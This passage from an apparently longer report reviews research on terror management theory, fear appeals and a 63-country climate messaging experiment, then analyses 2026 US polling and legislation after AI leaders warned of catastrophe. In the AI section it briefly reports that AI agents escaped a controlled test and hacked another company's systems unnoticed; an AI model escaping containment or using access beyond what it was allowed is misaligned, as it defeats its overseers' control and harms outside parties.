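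Leung et al. (2024), in *Do Pandemics Trigger Death Thoughts*, point out that a pandemic also makes people anxious about their health, which may cause similar reactions. A person who stops reading about COVID-19 may be afraid of being ill for a fortnight rather than of dying. Pyszczynski and others have suggested that some conservative Americans refused to wear masks as a later defence, because they saw orders to wear them as a threat to their freedom. These refusals fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people who value personal freedom dislike being ordered to do things.

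### One's own death and the end of humanity

Nearly all of these experiments reminded people of their own death. According to the theory, death is bearable because a person's family, country and culture outlast them. Human extinction would remove those too, so defending a culture should offer less comfort to someone who expects nobody to be left to carry it on.

Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2025), in *Apocalypse Now*, tested this by showing participants an apocalyptic, a destructive or a neutral video and varying whether they were reminded of their own death. Thoughts of death were most accessible among people who received both the apocalyptic video and the death reminder, but this combination reduced worldview defence. Rihs and colleagues conclude that imagining extinction undermines people's attempt to live on through their culture.

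If they are right, the usual studies of death reminders are a poor guide to how people respond to warnings of extinction, since even the direction of the effect may differ. The result needs repeating, though, because the usual effect of death reminders has been so hard to reproduce. In their first study, Treger and colleagues asked 47 people to write about all human life suddenly ending. On average, these people rated the anti-American author no differently from people who wrote about dental pain or about losing all their friends and family. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

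In other experiments, reported in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues gave participants an article predicting the end of humanity. People who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted it less than people who did not. In the second study, which had 81 participants, both groups were about equally willing to accept an unrelated scientific article, so believers were not just more trusting of such articles in general.

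In later studies, the researchers had some believers first think about living on through their influence on the world, which made them more resistant to the article. Levesque (2016), writing for the psychology news site PsyPost, describes one of these studies, with 144 participants, in which others thought about their own death or dental pain instead. Believers accepted the article less after thinking about their legacy than after thinking about either of the other topics. The pattern was the same in the last study, where the article put the end 50 to 200 years away so that participants need not fear for their children or grandchildren.

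These experiments suggest that people may reject a prediction of extinction because it threatens their hope of leaving something behind, independently of any fear of dying. A poll would count such people as disbelievers. The samples were small, with 74 people in the last study, and the researchers could not randomly assign anyone to believe in a soul. Religious and secular people differ in many other ways that could affect how they read the article. Accepting the article also does not necessarily mean wanting to prevent what it predicts. In the survey by Billet and colleagues, people who expected God to bring about the end gave less support to extreme action against global risks.

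### What the theory adds to simpler explanations

Hardly any of this research measured information avoidance directly. *Coping with mortality salience*, a study of how people in China cope with thoughts of death, cites one relevant finding, that reminders of a terrorist attack made people more anxious about death and therefore more likely to avoid information. The reminders also made people's attitudes less polarised, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear makes people hold more firmly to their own group's views.

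People sometimes switch off the news because it makes them think about dying. This is where terror management theory best fits information avoidance, but simpler accounts can explain it too. The dread model can do so without unconscious fear or symbolic immortality if feelings depend on attention as well as beliefs. Terror management theory's distinctive claim is that thoughts of death lead people to defend their culture, and large replications have failed to confirm this.

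The theory can explain why people ignore warnings of extinction only if the warnings make them think of death, those thoughts trigger a defence, and the defence is to ignore the danger. The first step is well supported, but the second is doubtful. In the best-known test of the third step that concerns a global threat, people became slightly more willing to accept the danger, at least for a few minutes. The theory may still describe how some people react, but it is too uncertain to be a reason to expect the public to turn away from such warnings.

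## Frightening messages and the belief that one can act

Health campaigns often use fear appeals, messages that try to change behavior by describing a threat. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet is an example. Researchers have tested fear appeals since the 1950s, and many expect their effect to depend on whether people think they can do something about the danger.

### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

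The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* in 1992. According to the model, people judge a frightening message in two steps. They first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they could carry it out.

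When people think they can prevent the harm, they try to control the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen. Otherwise, they try to control their fear, and may avoid the subject, deny the danger or dismiss the message as manipulation. A larger threat makes either response stronger.

Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, applied the model to a range of hazards:

| | High efficacy | Low efficacy |
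|---|---|---|
| High threat | People control the danger. Construction workers follow elaborate safety procedures. | People control their fear. Residents near a nuclear reactor tell themselves that an accident won't happen. |
| Low threat | People do nothing. Householders don't test for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer, although testing is cheap and easy. | People do nothing. Few worry about fluoride in their water or know what they would do about it. |

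People with moderate efficacy become more willing to act as the threat grows, until the threat outweighs their confidence that they can prevent it. Beyond what Witte calls this "critical point", they stop trying to prevent the danger and start trying to manage their fear.

Rational fatalists also take less care when a danger grows, but they need not be frightened. In Witte's model, people stop acting because they are defending themselves against fear. Telling people that an action works should help in both cases. Calming them without giving them anything to do should help only with the fear.

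After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll of people living near two French nuclear power stations. Only 11 percent wanted information on the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened. Most of them wanted information other than the odds, so they do not seem to have been avoiding the subject.

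### What the experiments found

Witte and Mike Allen's review of the experiments, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), found that strong fear appeals changed behavior most when the message also gave people a strong belief that they could act effectively. They produced the most defensive responses when the message did not, as the model predicts.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled a much larger set of 248 samples with 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the recommended direction by an average of *d* = 0.29, which means that about 61 percent of the people who saw them scored above the comparison group's median.

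| Type of message | Average effect (*d*) | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the action works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Says neither | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired on average. The only negative estimate was −0.11, for messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that raised their self-esteem. Its interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18, so these messages may have had no effect or a small positive one.

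Very frightening messages also worked no better on average than moderately frightening ones, with a difference of −0.05 and an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. This comparison is the most relevant to Witte's critical point, because a study needs at least three levels of fear to show that people respond to a moderate threat but give up on a severe one. Only 21 samples allowed the comparison, and their results ranged from −2.58 to 1.06, so the average near zero could combine a rise in some groups with a fall in others.

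### Whether fear can backfire

The psychologists Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok interpret the evidence less favorably. For a 2013 meta-analysis, they looked for experiments that measured people's behavior, not just their attitudes or intentions, and found very few. Across eight comparisons, fear appeals had an average effect on behavior of only 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. Threatening messages worked when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), but the effect was negative and almost statistically significant when efficacy was low.

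The two meta-analyses conflict less than they seem to, because they measure efficacy differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained a statement about efficacy. A smoker who already knows that quitting prevents cancer, and who feels able to quit, has high efficacy even if the message mentions neither. The 154 samples without such a statement therefore include many people whom Witte's model would expect to act. The average effect in these samples was positive, which shows that a frightening message can work without a statement about efficacy, but not that it works on people who feel helpless.

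In a later exchange, critics and defenders of fear appeals agreed that frightening messages do little for people with low efficacy unless something else raises their efficacy. They disagreed about whether such messages merely fail or do harm. The evidence of harm comes from a handful of experiments, too few to settle the matter.

### Whether the action works and whether one can do it

In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants to separate response efficacy from self-efficacy. They counted only intentions and behavior as outcomes, and found an average effect of 0.31.

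| Content of the frightening message | Average effect (*d*) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Says the action works | 0.35 | 81 |
| Doesn't mention whether it works | 0.18 | 60 |
| Casts doubt on whether it works | 0.23 | 17 |
| Says people can do it | 0.29 | 44 |
| Doesn't mention whether they can | 0.31 | 104 |
| Says it is difficult | 0.09 | 10 |

Telling people that a recommended action works roughly doubled the message's effect, but telling them that they could do it made no detectable difference. This may be because most of the actions were easy, and people rarely need to be told that they can, for example, get vaccinated. Only one of the 84 papers varied the two kinds of statement separately, so there is little direct evidence on how they compare.

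The third row fits Witte's model poorly. Under that model, a frightening message that casts doubt on the remedy should make people defensive, yet these messages still had a positive average effect. They may not have convinced people that the remedy was useless, or the comparison messages may have been weaker in other ways.

A comparison across studies cannot show that the efficacy statements caused the difference, because the studies also differed in topic and audience. Bigsby and Albarracín therefore separately analyzed 19 comparisons in which researchers varied the efficacy information within a single study. Adding this information to a frightening message increased intentions and behavior, with a large effect size of 0.79. However, some of these studies were very small, and six of them had a combined total of 340 participants.

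The two largest meta-analyses are not independent. They share an author, Dolores Albarracín, and the later one took all but 15 of its comparisons from the earlier one's sources. Neither showed much sign of publication bias.

Fear appeals also change feelings more than they change behavior. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that the messages raised fear by 1.00 standard deviation in the 71 samples that measured it, over three times their average effect on attitudes, intentions and behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found generally favorable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal made no difference.

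### A climate experiment in 63 countries

Climate change is a harder test than tetanus, because no one can protect themselves from it alone. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), 59,440 people in 63 countries read a passage from a literary text or received one of 11 short interventions. Experts from around the world had proposed these:

- frightening "doom and gloom" facts about the effects of climate change
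- material that made climate change feel closer to home
- examples of collective action that had succeeded
- a letter to a child, who would read it in the future, about what the writer was doing for the climate
- an exercise that connected people with their own future selves
- the scientific consensus on climate change
- what most other people really think about climate change
- evidence that social norms are changing
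- an invitation to join others who are already acting
- an appeal to moral values such as loyalty and respect for authority
- an appeal to protect the national way of life

Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs, the policies they supported and whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed.

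| Outcome | Scale | Most effective intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | 0–100 | making it feel closer | +2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | 0–100 | letter to a child | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | yes or no | frightening facts | +12.1% |
| Tree planting | 0–8 pages | none | several reduced it |

The frightening facts increased sharing the most but reduced the number of trees people planted. Their effect on support for climate policy depended on the audience. Support fell among people who had started out sceptical or unsure about climate change, even though the facts made sceptics more willing to share information.

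Campaigners who counted only shares would have considered the frightening message a great success, even though its results for trees would have led them to drop it. "Engagement" is therefore too vague a goal for a message about a catastrophe. The experiment did not measure how worried people were or how highly they ranked climate change among other problems.

### Why sharing rose and tree planting fell

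Vlasceanu and colleagues point to research showing that negative content drives much of what people read online. Someone who has just read something frightening may want to tell others, and sharing takes far less effort than the number task. Participants also only had to say that they would share the fact.

One possible explanation for the fall in tree planting is that the frightening message made planting a few trees seem futile. This would fit Witte's model, since the message emphasized the threat without saying that planting trees would help. But fear alone can't explain the pattern, because the letter to a child and the invitation to join others also reduced tree planting, and neither was meant to frighten anyone.

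Lack of time may explain more of it. The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people who have just spent several minutes on an exercise may want to finish the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, five interventions appeared to increase tree planting, including the scientific consensus and the evidence of changing norms, but some of the negative effects remained. This adjustment is not very reliable because the researchers did not randomise how long people took, and patient people may both read more slowly and complete more pages.

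People might also have felt that they had done their part by agreeing to share something. The researchers doubt this because people who were willing to share also planted more trees. That is weak evidence, since people who care about the climate will tend to do more of both. A better test would randomly vary whether people get the chance to share before they start planting trees.

The task also made it easier to detect harm than benefit. In the group that read the literary text, 53 percent completed all eight pages, so no message could have made those readers do more, but one that made them slightly less patient would have reduced the number of pages they completed.

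In a related experiment, academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting.

Vlasceanu and colleagues recommend tailoring messages to the audience. They report, for example, that a message about the scientific consensus raised policy support by 9 percent in Romania but lowered it by 5 percent in Canada. Such differences need more evidence, because the 411 Romanians were divided among 12 groups of about 34 people each, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

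### Fear, hope and solutions

The examples of successful collective action were the closest thing in the experiment to a message about collective efficacy. They increased belief in climate change even among people who had doubted it, and increased support for climate policy among people with moderate or strong beliefs. Their average effect on policy support was smaller than the letter's 2.6 percent, and they did not increase tree planting. These gains were modest, but unlike the frightening facts, the examples did not reduce sceptics' support for climate policy.

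Practical information does not always help either. Environmental organisations often invite people to calculate their carbon footprint, but *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a 2025 comparison of strategies, found that this feedback did not change behavior. Calculating a footprint shows people how much harm they do without showing them that doing less would make a noticeable difference. Fear appeals about health worked better when they included that kind of statement.

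One objection to hopeful messages is that they make people complacent. Whether they do should depend on what people become hopeful about. Suppose repairing a dam would cut a town's flood risk from 60 to 50 percent. One article reports that the climate is getting drier, so the risk is only 20 percent without repairs and 15 percent with them. Another reports a better repair technique that would cut the risk from 60 to 30 percent. Both articles are good news, but repairs would reduce the risk by only 5 percentage points in the first case, instead of 10, and by 30 in the second.

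In Witte's terms, the first article lowers the threat and the second raises efficacy. The objection is strongest against messages that lower the threat. The psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported in 2016 that messages about progress in reducing carbon emissions weakened people's motivation to help reduce them. By contrast, the "distancing works" article in Hayes and Clerk's COVID-19 experiment increased support for distancing without playing down the danger.

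Hope about other people's efforts can encourage or discourage action. It encourages people when success depends on many of them acting together, as in the valley below ten dams. But if volunteers need to fill 1,000 sandbags and 990 are already full, hearing about that progress gives people a reason to stay at home.

The 63-country experiment measured everything in one sitting, so it cannot show how long any of these effects last. Some of the fear appeals that Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed had later follow-ups, mostly on health topics:

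| When researchers measured the result | Message mentions death (samples) | Message doesn't mention death (samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.16 (70) | 0.34 (124) |
| 1 to 14 days later | 0.79 (5) | 0.02 (18) |
| More than 14 days later | 0.35 (14) | 0.46 (13) |

The effects do not fade steadily, but each row comes from different studies, and the middle row is too erratic to be very informative. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that the predictions of terror management theory had failed. The higher figures after a delay for messages that mention death might seem to support the theory, but the intervals overlap.

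### From personal health to political action

About 80 percent of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analyzed concerned health. In the eleven comparisons that concerned the environment or society, the average effect on intentions and behavior was only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 for the same category, based on 13 samples, but they also counted attitudes. Fear may therefore change what people think about a shared threat more than what they do about it, although the two analyses also differ in other ways.

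Witte quotes the risk communication expert Peter Sandman, who says radon should be an easy problem to solve because fixing it "offends no industry and costs no jobs" and needs individual rather than government action. Addressing most shared catastrophes would offend industries, eliminate jobs and require government action. Health campaigners can truthfully promise that a vaccine will protect the person who gets it, but political campaigners can only say that an action will work if enough people take part. Neither large meta-analysis examined conditional statements of this kind, so they provide no evidence about the form of efficacy that matters most in politics.

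Political action also usually has to continue over time. A campaign for a treaty may last years, which makes it more like regular exercise than a single vaccination, and fear appeals were only about half as effective for repeated actions as for one-off ones. Frightening messages may be most useful for actions that are closer to one-off, such as signing a petition or voting in a referendum.

Witte's categories are also harder to apply to politics. She counts angry protests by people living near a reactor as a way of controlling fear, along with denial and avoidance. But if the protests lead the government to close the reactor, they have controlled the danger. A researcher who classed all anger as defensive would have misclassified much of the movement against nuclear weapons.

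These experiments showed people a message they could have turned off in everyday life. The climate experiment also excluded 29 percent of the people who finished it, because they failed attention checks or a trial of the number task, so its results describe people who were paying attention. A frightening message might persuade most people who read it and still reach fewer people than a milder one, because those who least want to hear it never open it.

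## How the public and lawmakers have responded to warnings of AI catastrophe

In September 2026 the heads of several rival AI companies called for their industry to slow down. Pollsters asked Americans about the danger, and the country voted in November. These events allow a rough check of whether findings about how people respond to the threats of illness, climate change and nuclear war also apply to AI, though nearly all the evidence comes from the United States.

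### What each explanation predicts

One citizen can do almost nothing about AI, so learning about it has almost no practical benefit. The dread model therefore predicts that many people will avoid the subject. The other explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information avoidance | People who feel unable to act pay little attention to warnings | People who feel powerless follow the news closely |
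| Fatalism | People believe the warnings but see no point in doing anything | Believers support measures against the danger, even costly ones |
| Terror management | People dismiss the warnings or cling to their own side's views | Most people accept the danger, whatever their politics |
| Collective denial | Attention comes in waves, as people start or stop taking the danger seriously together | Attention changes slowly and steadily |

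The last prediction is the least specific. Bénabou showed that the same group can settle into either acceptance or denial, so a change in what people expect of each other could shift it from one to the other, but he did not predict when or how often this would happen.

Several of these explanations could account for inaction. People may also do nothing because they think a treaty would work but their own letter about it would not matter, or because they are busy, which is close to Fiske's explanation of inaction in the 1980s. What believers read and which policies they support are better evidence of their reasons.

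### The warnings of September 2026

Some AI workers had raised concerns publicly before then. On July 28, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Over the summer, AI agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company knew at first, according to *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026). Early in September, a researcher left OpenAI's rival Anthropic over concerns that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

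Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown the same month. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk did too, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) also lists Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, among them.

People usually find a warning more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest, and these executives had much to lose from slower progress. But rules that slow everyone down can also protect the leading companies, and frightening claims about a product make it sound powerful. In a poll Politico commissioned that month, about half of Americans said AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity really believed it, while 26 percent called the warnings marketing.

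### How many people believe the danger is real

In the same poll's most widely reported result, 63 percent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Seventeen percent called it "almost certain", 20 percent "significant" and 26 percent "moderate". Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online between September 13 and 15.

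"Moderate" could mean 5 percent to one person and 40 percent to another, so the total covers very different beliefs. Answers of "almost certain" are also hard to interpret, because some people may have meant it loosely. A stricter question gives a lower figure. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between May 29 and June 3, in which 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction.

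Polls that ask about worry get higher numbers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

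Belief and worry are therefore both common, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people protect themselves from the thought of extinction by refusing to believe in it.

### Whether people avoid the subject

Most Americans say they have been paying attention to news about AI. In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 69 percent said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Earlier in the year, before these calls, 78 percent told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, while 4 percent had come across nothing.

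If the Reuters figure is right, at most 31 percent of Americans avoided the news about a slowdown. The true share is probably much smaller, because that 31 percent includes people who were busy, uninterested or following other stories. But people tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, and someone who saw one headline and turned the page could honestly say they had followed the story. Following a story that is on every channel also takes little effort, so it does not show that people would choose to learn more.

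Researchers do not seem to have tested the prediction properly, which would require measuring how much control people feel they have over AI and then offering them something unwelcome to read about it. Pollsters have often asked Americans whether they fear AI, but rarely whether they think its development is inevitable, whether they could influence it, or whether they stop paying attention when it comes up. Billet and colleagues included technological risks, but they measured felt control over the end of the world in general, which is not the same as felt control over AI.

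The evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press report (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expected self-driving trucks to take jobs, perhaps including his. He also brought up the film *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know," he said. Theusch feels powerless, but he has thought about the subject and was willing to discuss it with a reporter, so he is not much of an avoider. People who do avoid the subject are unlikely to give interviews about it.

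### Belief without priority

The gap between believing in the danger and ranking it as important is much better documented. Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them answer in their own words. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters. Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted to hear candidates for Congress talk about (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*).

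| Source and date | What people ranked | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, January 2026 | 39 issues | 29th |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | their top two issues | 6% chose it |
| Daniller and colleagues, July 2026 | one issue for candidates to discuss | under 4% |
| Gallup, July 2026 | the country's most important problem | under 0.5% |

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no category for AI. The nearest, "advancement of computers/technology", has not risen above 1 percent in 2026. Gallup might count an answer such as "AI is going to take my job" under unemployment, but only 1 percent named unemployment or jobs in July, so reclassifying those answers would change little.

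Jain's survey allows a more direct comparison because the same people answered both questions. Twenty-seven percent thought extinction likely, and 25 percent of the whole sample thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and ranked AI that high, or roughly one in 14 of those who thought it likely. Among the other 73 percent, about one in 18 ranked AI that high. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but people who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly more likely to treat it as a priority than people who don't.

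This is not strong evidence of denial or numbness, because few people normally name dangers that have not yet disrupted most people's lives. In Gallup's July survey, only 1 percent named the environment, pollution or climate change, although about two-thirds of Americans have said they worry about global warming. Two percent named war in general or the fear of it. People mostly named poor leadership (28 percent), immigration (12 percent), the economy in general (11 percent) and the cost of living (11 percent).

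Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos, gives the simplest explanation in techyes' *Ai midterm elections data centers jobs* (2026). He says there is "a certain amount of oxygen" for the issues on people's minds, so in a crowded year a new issue has to be acute to get attention. Jain similarly suggests that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, after which opinion could change quickly. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but supported bans in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most used. This fits Jain's suggestion, though the two industries differ from others in many ways.

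AI has been a low priority for the public, but Blue Rose found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI now ranks above guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue in the firm's polling. AI could still rank 29th despite both results, since those issues may also rank low. The results also reflect all concerns about AI, including lost jobs and inequality, so little can be inferred from them about fear of extinction.

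Most of these surveys came before the September warnings, but the election provides a later, indirect check. Voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned about economic issues (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*).

### What people support and what they do

Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll favored AI safety rules, which fatalists should consider pointless. Eighty-six percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent were opposed. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

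These figures give a rough upper limit on how common fatalism could be. Since 86 percent supported the standards, at most 14 percent were concerned about human survival but did not support them. That is 19 percent of the 73 percent who were concerned, so at least four in five worried Americans support a measure against the danger.

This upper limit is approximate, because a person can think extinction is unavoidable and still want standards to prevent fraud or protect children. Saying yes to a pollster also commits a person to nothing. When Public First offered a starker choice, 48 percent wanted to pause development because AI was already "good enough", while 31 percent wanted it to continue for its benefits. Still, Americans' answers on AI resemble their answers on the nuclear freeze, which most of them supported but did very little to bring about.

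There is little evidence on what people have done about AI, and there seem to be no good national figures for how many have joined protests or written to their representatives about AI catastrophe. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. Nothing so far suggests that any AI protest has approached the size of the 1982 disarmament march in New York.

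The clearest public opposition to AI concerns the data centers that run it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. The issue featured in several major races. Voters may have been thinking of noise or land rather than human survival, so their opposition is not evidence of action against extinction. But a data center is a specific project that affects its neighbors and that a local council can refuse. People who want a slower AI industry have no equally obvious place to object to the training of a dangerous model.

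### Party differences and waves of attention

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned. At first, this seems to show people clinging to their own side's views, as terror management theory predicts.

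A simpler explanation is that people take cues from politicians they trust. President Donald Trump has dismissed warnings about AI and human extinction and made AI an economic priority. This gives his supporters a reason to doubt the warnings and his opponents a reason to believe them, whether or not either group is thinking about death. The theory also does not explain why so many of his supporters disagree with him. In the Politico poll, 60 percent of people who voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters. Forty-four percent of Trump's voters wanted a pause.

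Polls show little sign yet of the sudden shift in opinion that collective denial would make possible. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. But a three-point change could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed since March.

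Comparing results from different pollsters could make public concern appear to rise when it hasn't. In April, 44 percent told Public First that AI was developing too quickly, and in late September, 64 percent told the Associated Press and NORC, a research center in Chicago, that it was developing "too fast". The two polls offered different answer choices to different samples, so the 20-point gap may be due more to method than to the warnings. If attention did jump after a month of alarming headlines, news coverage alone could explain it.

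### How politicians have responded

Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that included outside testing and government power to block risky training. The Trump adviser David Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Other politicians have responded to the warnings by calling for regulation. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wants to "pump the brakes" until the country has mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

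| Proposal | Main sponsor | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | no binding federal safety standards in its revised form |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | a discussion draft with one Republican backer | government evaluators inside companies, and power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

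None of them had become law by December 4, and neither had a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

Some legislators have drafted bills to block dangerous models. Those who stay silent could be avoiding the subject, but they also have an ordinary electoral reason to focus on other issues. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff chose the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Ninety-three percent chose the cost of living and 6 percent chose AI or data centers, with little difference between Democratic and Republican staff. American legislators often misjudge what their constituents think, but these staff seem to have understood voters' priorities fairly well. Even a politician who privately fears AI would have good reason to talk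 about prices if they want to be re-elected.

Voters may not punish a politician for acting on AI, even though the issue has low salience. In Pew's July survey, 51 percent of Americans said they agreed with neither party on AI policy, far more than the 33 percent who said so about the budget deficit, the next highest issue. Commenting on an earlier survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the political scientist Matt Levendusky said the public was waiting to see what politicians would do, and that either party could benefit from a convincing answer. Neither has given one so far, and in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about four in ten Americans said they trusted neither party on AI.

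### China, lobbying and honest disagreement

Competition with China explains the president's position better than the public's. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, fewer than half of Americans said competing with China should be a high priority for the government's AI policy, while about eight in ten said this of keeping AI under human control. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people which was more important, 73 percent chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent chose staying ahead of other countries. But the country could fall behind whether or not the public cares, and officials may have to weigh consequences that voters can ignore.

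Lobbying could explain why popular rules have not passed. Groups tied to the AI industry have put millions of dollars into competitive congressional races, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), a repost of a Politico article. But the industry does not always win. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) reports that Congress almost unanimously defeated a moratorium on state AI regulation, although Trump later gave the industry much of what it wanted by executive order. We also cannot tell from campaign spending figures whether money changed anyone's vote, since donors prefer candidates who already agree with them.

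Some people have considered the danger and concluded that it is small or worth accepting. In a Quinnipiac poll, a quarter of Americans said they were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, about AI threatening human survival. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey, 49.5 percent rejected the idea that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and 35.6 percent thought it would be irresponsible not to create it. Saying that all of these people are avoiding the issue would assume that the warnings are correct and that nobody could honestly disagree.

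In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Such distrust can lead people to doubt that the technology is as powerful as these leaders claim, or to fear it more because of who is in charge.

Voters' other priorities explain the most with the fewest assumptions. They explain why AI risk ranks low even among people who believe in the danger, why results on climate change are similar, and why politicians who want to be re-elected are cautious. Information avoidance may also contribute, but the available polls could not detect it.

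### Whether AI development can be stopped

People who oppose a slowdown often say that nobody can stop AI. Kelly Opp, a retirement-age Republican in New Mexico who was not bothered by the speed of AI's progress, told the Associated Press that "once you get that ball rolling, it progresses fast on its own". If AI can be stopped, this belief may be the most important form of fatalism about it, because it could discourage even people who accept every warning from acting.

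Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, cite research showing that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable. They compare three influential texts: one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster progress; and one by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms such as surveillance. They argue that all three schools of thought treat the technology's path as fixed, and that this narrows the policies governments consider.

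Oldenburg and Papyshev's own account of the texts partly contradicts this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts disaster if companies build superhuman AI, but its forecast is not fatalistic because it depends on what people do, and the institute asks governments to agree to halt or strictly regulate development. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that the Distributed AI Research Institute describes AI as something people can reshape or refuse. The study uses only one text for each school, so it cannot show how common a belief in inevitability is, even among experts.

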